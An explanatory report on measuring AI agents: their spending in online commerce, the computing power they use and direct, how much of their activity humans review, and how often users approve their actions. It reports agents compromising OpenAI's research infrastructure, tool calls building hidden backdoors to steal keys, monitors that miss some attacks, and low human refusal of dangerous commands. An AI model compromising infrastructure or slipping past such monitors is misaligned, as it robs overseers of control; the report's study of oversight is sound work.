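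Juniper Research expects agentic commerce to reach $8 billion worldwide in 2026, according to commercetools, which makes software for online shops. That averages $22 million a day over the whole year, whereas Stripe recorded $5 million a day at the peak, when agents had only just become widely available. Juniper's figure is plausible only if Stripe's data covers a small part of the market or if Juniper's definition includes much that Stripe's doesn't.

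### Large multiples of an unknown number

Forter reports that agentic orders on its network in Cyber Week 2026 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. It doesn't give the number of orders for either year, so the total can't be calculated. If agents placed 10 orders in the comparable period of 2025, they placed 1,970 in 2026, worth about $430,000 at Forter's average order value of $218. If they placed 1,000 in 2025, they placed 197,000 in 2026, worth about $43 million. Forter approved $9.9 billion of purchases over the same days in 2026, so the agents' share would be 0.004% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

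A large multiple is almost automatic when growth starts near zero. 虎嗅网 names new product launches and better detection as two other causes. Forter's dates suggest that detection matters, since it first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after Muse launched. Orders from an agent don't count towards Forter's agentic total until Forter can recognise the agent, and the total then jumps. Real growth was probably large as well, since Forter's agentic orders rose sixteenfold between the start of September and the end of November, when personal agents went on sale.

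Shopify, whose software runs online shops, reported a much smaller multiple. Its president, Harley Finkelstein, said that sales through AI agents in its Shop app were about 3.3 times their level a year earlier, Ehsan reports. Shopify gave no dollar figure for these sales. Its merchants' total sales on Black Friday were $7.6 billion, according to The Agile Brand Guide. Shopify's multiple may be smaller because its agent sales started from a larger number, so the gap between 3.3 and 197 doesn't mean that agents did worse there. A channel that grows from $10 million to $33 million gains far more than one that grows from $10,000 to $1.97 million.

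Visit counts are an even less direct measure of spending. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents rose fourfold in one month. *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (Marketplace, 2026) cites early Adobe data showing that AI services referred over 150% more visits to retail sites than a year before. An agent that compares prices at 20 shops makes 20 visits but at most one purchase. Adobe's figure counts people who clicked a link in an AI service, which doesn't require an agent.

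### What agents buy, and how they check out

On Forter's network, the average agentic order in the 2026 peak season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. People may use agents for a different mix of purchases, and travel orders, which average $509, raise the agentic average, so the gap doesn't mean that agents make people spend twice as much. A few large purchases also raise the average substantially. Over the 90 days to 29 November, the average agentic order was $237, although 72% of orders were below $200. The tenth of orders above $500 contributed at least $70 of that average.

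The people who use agents may differ from other shoppers too. PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy users of AI for shopping expected to spend 46% more than average. Wahba reports that Michael Bender, the chief executive of the department store Kohl's, said agentic commerce was still small but drew customers who spent more than usual.

Bain estimates that agents make 0.4% of purchases but account for only 0.2% of spending, which implies that their average order is half the usual size. Forter's figures imply that it is more than double. Bain's looser definition and worldwide scope might include many small purchases that don't occur at Forter's merchants. Until the two firms publish comparable counts, it isn't safe to assume that agents' share of spending is either higher or lower than their share of purchases.

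| Agent | Share of agentic orders, 23–29 November | Average order over 90 days | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Store pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Store pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

The last column of these Forter figures suggests that agentic orders have become harder to count. When an agent buys through a commerce protocol, it connects directly to the shop's checkout, so the shop knows the buyer is an agent. An agent that uses store pages checks out on the same website as human customers, and the shop or its fraud-screening company has to detect it. The share of agentic orders placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November, so most are now counted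 only if detection software identifies them. The number of protocol orders may still have grown, because total orders grew about sixteenfold over roughly the same period. Even if the protocol share fell from 85% to 20%, there would be nearly four times as many protocol orders.

AI agents spend little partly because of what shoppers want and partly because sellers restrict them. Human Forward tested 200 sites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands didn't let AI assistants complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网. Amazon blocks Muse, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict what agents can do.

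### Spending that these counts miss

The American figures are a poor guide to agent spending in China. 凤凰网 reports that Chinese platforms mostly build AI assistants into their own apps or connect them directly to their sales systems, which also handle delivery and returns. Alibaba, for example, owns both the Qwen assistant and the Taobao marketplace, and its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay. One group of companies can thus take the request, place the order and collect the money without an American payment processor. Chinese agents could therefore be spending more than American ones without changing Stripe's total. The platform would also decide whether a purchase counts as the agent's when the user taps a button to confirm it.

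Programs can also pay one another in stablecoins, digital tokens usually worth one dollar. Under x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, an agent requests a paid web page or piece of data, and the server replies with a price. The agent then signs a transfer of stablecoins and gets the data. A public ledger records these transfers, so they are easy to add up, but it doesn't identify who owns the two wallets. Someone who controls both can send the same dollar back and forth 10,000 times and create $10,000 of apparent trade at little cost. The raw number of transfers is therefore weak evidence of what agents buy, and an analyst estimating genuine spending has to remove these circular payments, along with tests and speculation in other tokens.

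Business purchases are hard to isolate too. Konrad notes that work-focused agents such as Skydive and Town also buy through Link, so Stripe's $20 million may include some business spending. Firms' agents also spend money without placing an order. When a programming agent rents extra servers on a company's existing account, the charge is added to the monthly cloud bill, which may not show whether an employee or an agent rented them.

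Older automated systems handle far more money than AI agents do. Meta took in about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, most of it through automated auctions. That is roughly $440 million a day, more than 20 times what Stripe recorded from agents over the whole weekend. Trading programs turn over even larger amounts, but they can buy and sell the same shares many times a day, so their turnover isn't comparable with money spent in shops.

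### The figures side by side

| Figure | What it counts | Who published it, and their interest |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, four days in 2026 | Orders placed by agents and recorded by Stripe, possibly only through Link | Stripe, which earns money from payments; relayed by Landymore |
| 197 times the 2025 peak season | Growth in agentic orders on Forter's network, with no total | Forter, which sells fraud screening and advises shops on admitting agents |
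| $218 against $98 | Average agentic order and average direct purchase on the same network | Forter, as above |
| 3.3 times the previous year | Growth in Shop app sales through agents, with no total | Shopify, whose shares rose 6% after the announcement; relayed by Ehsan |
| 0.4% of transactions, 0.2% of value | Agentic purchases worldwide, perhaps including those that agents only influenced | Bain, which advises retailers; relayed by Ehsan |
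| $8 billion in 2026 | Forecast of agentic commerce worldwide | Juniper Research, which sells market forecasts; relayed by commercetools, which sells shop software |
| $12 billion in one year | Extra Amazon sales supported by its shopping assistant | Kearney, a consultancy; relayed by Wahba |
| $67 billion, Cyber Week 2025 | Worldwide sales that AI influenced, including through recommendations | Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers |
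| $75.8 billion, Cyber Week 2026 | Forecast of "AI-driven sales" | Salesforce, as above; relayed by The Agile Brand Guide |

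## How much computing power do AI agents use and direct?

AI agents consume computing power when their own models run, and they can direct more of it by starting programs on other machines. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model makes arithmetic mistakes. The agent spends an hour reading old results, which consumes $40 of computing power, and then starts a test that runs on 64 chips for a day. At $3 per chip-hour, the test costs about $4,600. The agent directed that $4,600 of computing power if it chose the test, but not if the researcher specified the test and the agent only typed the command. Most published figures cover only the computing power that agents consume, which is the $40 in this example.

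### What the world's chips could run

In the broadest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series of short analyses, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI combined data on all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026 with its Inference Performance Index, which rates how well chips run trained models. Total computing capacity here means how many calculations the chips can do per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI.

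Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while total calculating power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of calculating power could support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. This is largely because newer chips suit agents better. A language model writes its output one small piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch a lot of data from memory for each piece. Faster memory can therefore speed up an agent even if the chip does no more calculations per second. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

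The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the index matches the work agents do. It also includes chips as soon as manufacturers sell them, although some may sit unused for months until a data centre has enough electricity to run them.

The main limitation of capacity figures is that they don't measure how much computing power agents use. The same chips can train new models, answer chatbot questions or rank advertisements, so capacity would have grown just as much if nobody had run an agent all year. If agents took up 10% of capacity at the start of the year and 20% at the end, their use of computing power grew about ninefold. If their share instead fell to 5%, their use only slightly more than doubled.

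### How much agents use

Token counts are a closer measure of actual use. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies measure and bill most model use in tokens. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at the company generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex, its programming agent.

That share is probably far above the average elsewhere, since these people work for the company that makes the agent. It is also a poor measure of how often they choose an agent over a chatbot. For example, someone who asks a chatbot nine questions, with 500-token answers, and gives an agent one 40,000-token job uses the agent for 90% of their tokens but only 10% of their requests.

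By June 2026, the median user in OpenAI's research department was generating 56 times as many tokens as in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. The median rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Emberson found that the monetary value of researchers' use grew at a similar pace (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

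OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher at the company used more than $600 of model time a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day in November. These totals are based on API prices, which outside customers pay, so a price cut would lower them even if the researchers used just as many chips. The August figures also leave out the chips that ran the researchers' experiments, which account for the $4,600 in the example above.

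### Counting agents and their hours

OpenAI also adds up how long its agents run and divides the total into eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). A researcher who leaves four agents running for eight hours adds four agent-workdays, whether the agents solve the problem or repeat the same mistake. In the September post, OpenAI cautioned that it counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers, and that its data covers most but not all agent use.

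Agent hours grew much more slowly than spending. The ratio rose about 1.8-fold in three months, whereas spending that doubles every month rises eightfold. If both trends held over the same three months and the number of staff changed little, an hour of agent work cost more than four times as much in November as in August. This could be because agents used more expensive models or spent less of their time waiting.

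An agent uses almost no computing power while it waits for a person, and agents may spend much of their time waiting. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions are about 80% idle waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for people caused 80% of the delays in sessions. In a ten-hour session, the first figure implies eight hours of waiting, while the second implies 1.6 hours if delays total two hours. If agents do wait 80% of the time, and the six-to-one ratio includes the waiting, they work only 1.2 hours for each hour an employee works.

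Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Running around the clock, they would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour days every day. Comparing that with OpenAI's ratio would require knowing how many people Anthropic employs on the same work and whether the 30,000 includes agents that are waiting.

A single project can use agents on a similar scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or about 148,000 per agent per hour, so they can't have spent much time waiting for people. But OpenAI chose the problem, and the token count doesn't measure how much the agents decided for themselves.

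### Who decides what the chips work on

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August comes closer to measuring how much computing power agents direct, but it describes tasks, and some tasks need far more computing power than others. Cleaning up a data set may use almost none, while a large training run can use more than thousands of smaller jobs combined. Claude could therefore lead 26% of the work while directing 2% or 50% of the computing power.

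Anthropic has also measured how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research. IT之家 reports that the company used data from 13 to 20 July and warned against treating safety's share of the chips as its share of the overall effort, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The measure sorts computing power by purpose and doesn't record whether a person or an agent chose each experiment.

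OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fits its statement that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But token counts can badly understate the importance of planning, because a short instruction like "Run the larger version next" could occupy thousands of chips for a week.

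The agents also still need help. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Checking a training run can affect how a lot of computing power is used, because a person may stop the run if the agent reports a fault.

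People at OpenAI have redirected computing power on a large scale. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it placed extra security restrictions on its new model, Astra. Over the following week, the chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. People could still decide where the chips went, but this hadn't prevented agents from compromising the company's research infrastructure.

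Pistillo and colleagues give two different accounts of who makes the most important decisions. In their summary, they infer from the 26% that companies are increasingly handing agents high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. In the body of the report, they say that companies have delegated decision-making less than any other part of AI research, and that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They think companies may soon begin to delegate these too.

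The account in the body fits the evidence better. Even when Claude leads a task, a person approves the output, and an average over thousands of research tasks can't show who decides to release a model. There are signs of change in lower-level decisions. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Those agents directed computing power, but within a project that people had chosen.

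The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents choose many of the steps, and in some projects the experiments, but not that they decide which large models a company trains or releases. The figures also don't show how much computing power goes to experiments that agents chose. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents may allocate at their own discretion.

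### How much agent activity people review

A person can correct an agent's bad choice only if they learn about it. At Anthropic, monitoring software checks transcripts of what agents did and flags about 100,000 a week. Staff then read roughly 50 of the highest-priority ones.

Anthropic hasn't published the total number of transcripts, but it reported that the software flags one or two in every thousand. At that rate, the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week imply a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts, and one in 2,000 of those flagged.

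Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that humans review less than 0.01% of agent activity. This is correct, but Anthropic's rate is at least 100 times lower than 0.01%. The higher limit also covers OpenAI, whose figures imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of its programming agents' transcripts went on to further review.

The 30,000 agents, which would together run for about 300 million minutes a week, provide a rough check on the total. At that rate, 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts would average three to six minutes each. Anthropic's count of more than a billion agent decisions in August works out at about two to five per transcript. If all these figures cover the same agents, most transcripts must be short. This could be because agents split their work into small jobs and pass them to other agents, each of which leaves its own transcript.

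The review rate covers only safety reviewers on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Employees also read what their own agents produce, though often not all of it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading everything would take even non-technical employees half their working week. The separate automated monitor, which can block actions before they take effect, stopped more than 20,000 in August.

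The 50 transcripts aren't a random sample either, because they're the ones that software ranked as most serious. Reading those is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, since 50 random transcripts would probably contain none, but it can't show how many problems the software missed. Even if 50 random transcripts contained no problems, up to about 6% of all transcripts could still have them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

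Outsiders have had only limited success in checking the companies' figures. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR concluded that AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of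 its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures such as these.

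## How much freedom do users give AI agents in practice?

Employees of AI companies use agents far more heavily than other people do, so their habits are a poor guide to how closely ordinary programmers, shoppers or office workers supervise agents. The best evidence on everyone else comes from the usage records of companies that sell agents. Researchers can use these records to work out how long an agent runs before a person steps in and how often users let it act without asking. It is much harder to tell whether users looked at an action before approving it.

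### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some are whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Others come from the public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude. The API data cover a wider range of uses, but Anthropic could only study single tool calls because it couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same job.

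Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the new users changed the mix of turns and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

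Running time is an imperfect measure of freedom. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so turns can get shorter even as users hand over more. The increase in running time was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to the increase, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the tasks people give Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A model read requests from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request. In December 2025, 2.1% of users made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

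One such request a month is enough to count, so the measure doesn't distinguish an occasional experiment from a daily habit. A large task also doesn't imply much freedom if the user approves every command. Outside OpenAI, about 64% of individual Codex users and 67% of those with company accounts never ran two agents at once in the week before 11 June. Codex users made up under 1% of the individuals who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks.

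### Approving less, interrupting more

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could turn these requests off. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the approval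 rate among those who stayed even if nobody changed their mind.

In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. A rising interruption rate is therefore better evidence that users care about the quality of the work than that they would catch a harmful action.

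Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval in 11%. Supervision therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement about when to stop, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

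How often an agent consults its user also depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive operations, with the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, which continues on its own once started. Someone who switches from ChatGPT Agent to Comet gives up those approvals but may not trust AI any more than before. Firms that build their own agents tend to limit their autonomy. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

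### A million tool calls

To study agents beyond programming, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

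We say "appeared" because Claude made these judgements. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they had Claude read each call with its surrounding instructions and conversation, and checked its accuracy on internal data. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none. For instance, an agent that screens customers' messages reads text written by people, though nobody is directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though they would miss any review that a customer's staff did later in a system Anthropic can't see.

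People were also less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% share of irreversible actions comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's internal agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and at the same rate, a billion tool calls would include 8 million irreversible ones. Longer jobs are also more likely to include an irreversible call. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

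Most of those irreversible actions would be harmless, such as sending a routine reminder. The group of actions with the highest average risk score, 6.0 out of 10, consisted of building hidden backdoors to steal access keys, but Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. However, sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many small changes. A programming agent that edits files 300 times is 300 times as likely to enter the sample as an agent that makes one payment, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. The irreversible share could be much higher among agents that handle money or correspondence.

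### What the tools allow

Anthropic could observe only agents that run on Claude. Stein's study covers agents built on any company's models, because it examines 177,436 tools that developers have published for agents to use. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers bundle them into small programs called MCP servers, which anyone can download.

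A model classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action based on its description. People who classified tools without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools developers had published, so they were downloaded disproportionately often.

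Stein also estimated how much was at stake in the work each tool supports. The model matched the tool to a task in the O\*NET database, and existing tables linked the task to an occupation. Each occupation has an O\*NET score from 0 to 100, based on a survey of workers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances. Stein called scores above 75 high-stakes and scores from 50 to 75 medium-stakes. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with many more high-stakes action tools than expected from the general pattern.

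These scores describe occupations, so they can be misleading for individual tools. A program that processes medical images gets a doctor's score even though it can't prescribe anything. A tool for editing files gets a moderate score, but an agent could use it to delete a company's records.

The 65% is a share of downloads, not of tool calls. A software team whose system installs the same server on every new virtual machine could add 1,000 downloads in a week without making a single call, while an office worker who uses a chatbot's built-in calendar connection every day adds no downloads. Stein also had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each download counts as nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads files.

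Download data existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein warns that it may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and IT tools accounted for 90% of downloads, but about 80% of use on Smithery, a site that records when agents use a server. This suggests that the download figures moderately overstate software's dominance.

### Monitoring payment tools

In a trial with Britain's financial authorities, including the Bank of England, Stein tested whether the method could warn regulators about a new kind of payment before it became common. A model searched the descriptions for tools that could make payments and graded how independently an agent could use them. Human checkers agreed with the model's labels 83% of the time. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Among these, Stein found a trend towards direct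 cryptocurrency payments, which worries regulators because such payments are harder to reverse and get less oversight.

The authorities would use such a count to decide which firms to interview and whose usage data to request, but would not act on it alone. Public tools are worth watching because they can appear well before mass-market products. For example, an independent developer published a Google Calendar tool for agents in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered its own and eight months before OpenAI did.

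The number of payment servers seems to have grown only about as fast as public agent tools in general. It rose about 34-fold, while the number of public agent tools of every kind rose about 36-fold over the same 13 months. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. The payment server count also doesn't include amounts, so those 1,578 servers could have moved millions of dollars or almost nothing, and it excludes private tools inside banks.

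Another weakness of the monitor has grown since the trial. An agent with a general browser tool can pay at any online checkout without a dedicated payment tool. By late November 2026, agents were placing 80% of their orders on Forter's network through ordinary store pages. A regulator who tracked only payment servers would have missed these orders.

### What people delegate and what they say they want

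*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use agents for everyday errands in Perplexity's Comet. It analysed hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity. The study counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email account. A model sorted all the agentic queries of 100,000 users into 90 tasks.

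Productivity work made up 36% of these queries, learning 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Of the ten most common tasks, seven were searching, summarising or navigating a site, and none was completing a purchase. Comet's users therefore often had the agent click and read for them but made the decision that followed themselves.

The study has no data on how often users approved or stopped an action. It leaves out business accounts and private browsing. It also leaves out the rare queries that triggered more than one browser-control or application call, which may have been the most complex tasks. Its users were early enthusiasts, and people with access from the first day made nine times as many agentic queries, on average, as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone. The data ends almost a year before Muse and Dots brought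 personal agents to a wider public.

Surveys can ask about tasks that few people have delegated yet. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it. People chose the entire task in 15% of the 2,601 answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest.

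| Area | Would delegate all of the task | Would delegate none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

People were more evenly divided over delegating personal finance than travel. Some would hand over the whole job, and a slightly larger group would hand over nothing. This matters for forecasts of agents' spending because an average would not show the split.

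Wheeler and colleagues also asked people open to some automation how they wanted the AI to work, and emphasise these respondents' wish to keep final authority. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a similar power. Others may have taken it for granted, so the true share could be much higher, but the written answers alone don't show that most people insist on a veto. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since everyone had used AI before and 62% viewed it positively.

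Programmers' behaviour looks permissive compared with these wishes. People wanted to delegate the whole task in 15% of answers, while experienced Claude Code users waived every approval in more than 40% of sessions. But programmers can run the code to see whether it works and can often restore an earlier version, while people can't test or undo a conversation about their mental health in the same way. Waiving approvals is also different from delegating a whole task, because the programmer can still interrupt the agent and reject the result.

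Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. That fits the pattern among Claude Code users, but the effect is small, and people who like delegating were probably more likely to try AI in the first place.

### When approval becomes a habit

Approval protects a user only if the user would sometimes refuse. People tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In experiments that Wheeler and colleagues review, people followed an AI's advice more often when it came with explanations, but their joint decisions were no more accurate, partly because they also followed wrong advice. Making people think before they saw the advice reduced this overreliance, but they found the system less pleasant to use.

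Agents also cause approval fatigue, since they may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

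Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they evidently read at least some of what it showed them, and the 97% alone isn't proof that they were careless.

To find out whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic commissioned the kind of test that Apollo Research recommends, with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on programming tasks with the agent and approved or refused its commands as they went. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session about 17% did, but after 50 or more requests the figure fell to about 5%. The researchers also ran the same commands past auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

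| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester's judgement to the automated check would have stopped just six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943.

The testers probably did worse than people would in their own work. They knew they were in a study and that the code wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also used the result to justify removing permission requests from its own product. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of the session. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour but points out that the automated check would let 11% of the harmful commands through.

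Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a programmer working on a live customer database has good reason to keep manual approval on, and mistakes there do more damage in either mode.

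The 73% is an upper limit on how often a person was present, and it doesn't measure how often that person had real authority. Suppose that agents like those in the February sample attempted 1,000 dangerous actions, spread evenly across their calls. A person would be involved in at most 730. If all those people had to approve the action and were as attentive as the testers, they would stop about 99. After 50 requests each, they would stop about 37. People protecting their own data might do several times better, but in many of the 730 cases the person would never see an approval request, because being "in the loop in some way" can mean only having typed the original instruction.

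Anthropic has since made the automated check the default. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise, and in late October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, a separate program examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Users are asked to approve actions manually again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both have the same blind spots. When Apollo Research tested the check with attacks designed to get past it, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

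The new default also makes the February figures hard to compare with later ones. Many choices that users previously approved with a keystroke now take effect without their approval, so the number of delegated decisions will have risen even among people who trust their agents no more than before.

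## How much web traffic comes from AI agents?

Software now requests more web pages than people do, but AI agents account for only a small part of those requests. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, attributed 57.5% of requests to bots in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. *Bad Bot Report 2026* (Imperva, 2026), published by a security firm, put automated traffic at 53% of all web traffic in 2025.

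Automated traffic means web requests from software of any kind, including search engines and criminals' password-guessing programs. Agent traffic is the part that AI agents produce while carrying out a task for a user. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, but in December 2025 it was only 1.7% of traffic from AI systems and a much smaller share of all traffic.

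### What each network sees

Cloudflare measures traffic only to sites that use its services, which make up more than 20% of the web, according to its blog post *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. The June figure covers only a selection of the sites Cloudflare hosts, according to an NBC News article that the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted as *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*. The bot share also varies. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put it at about 56%, with a peak of 62% in the previous week, and reported that bots made more than 90% of requests from Gibraltar.

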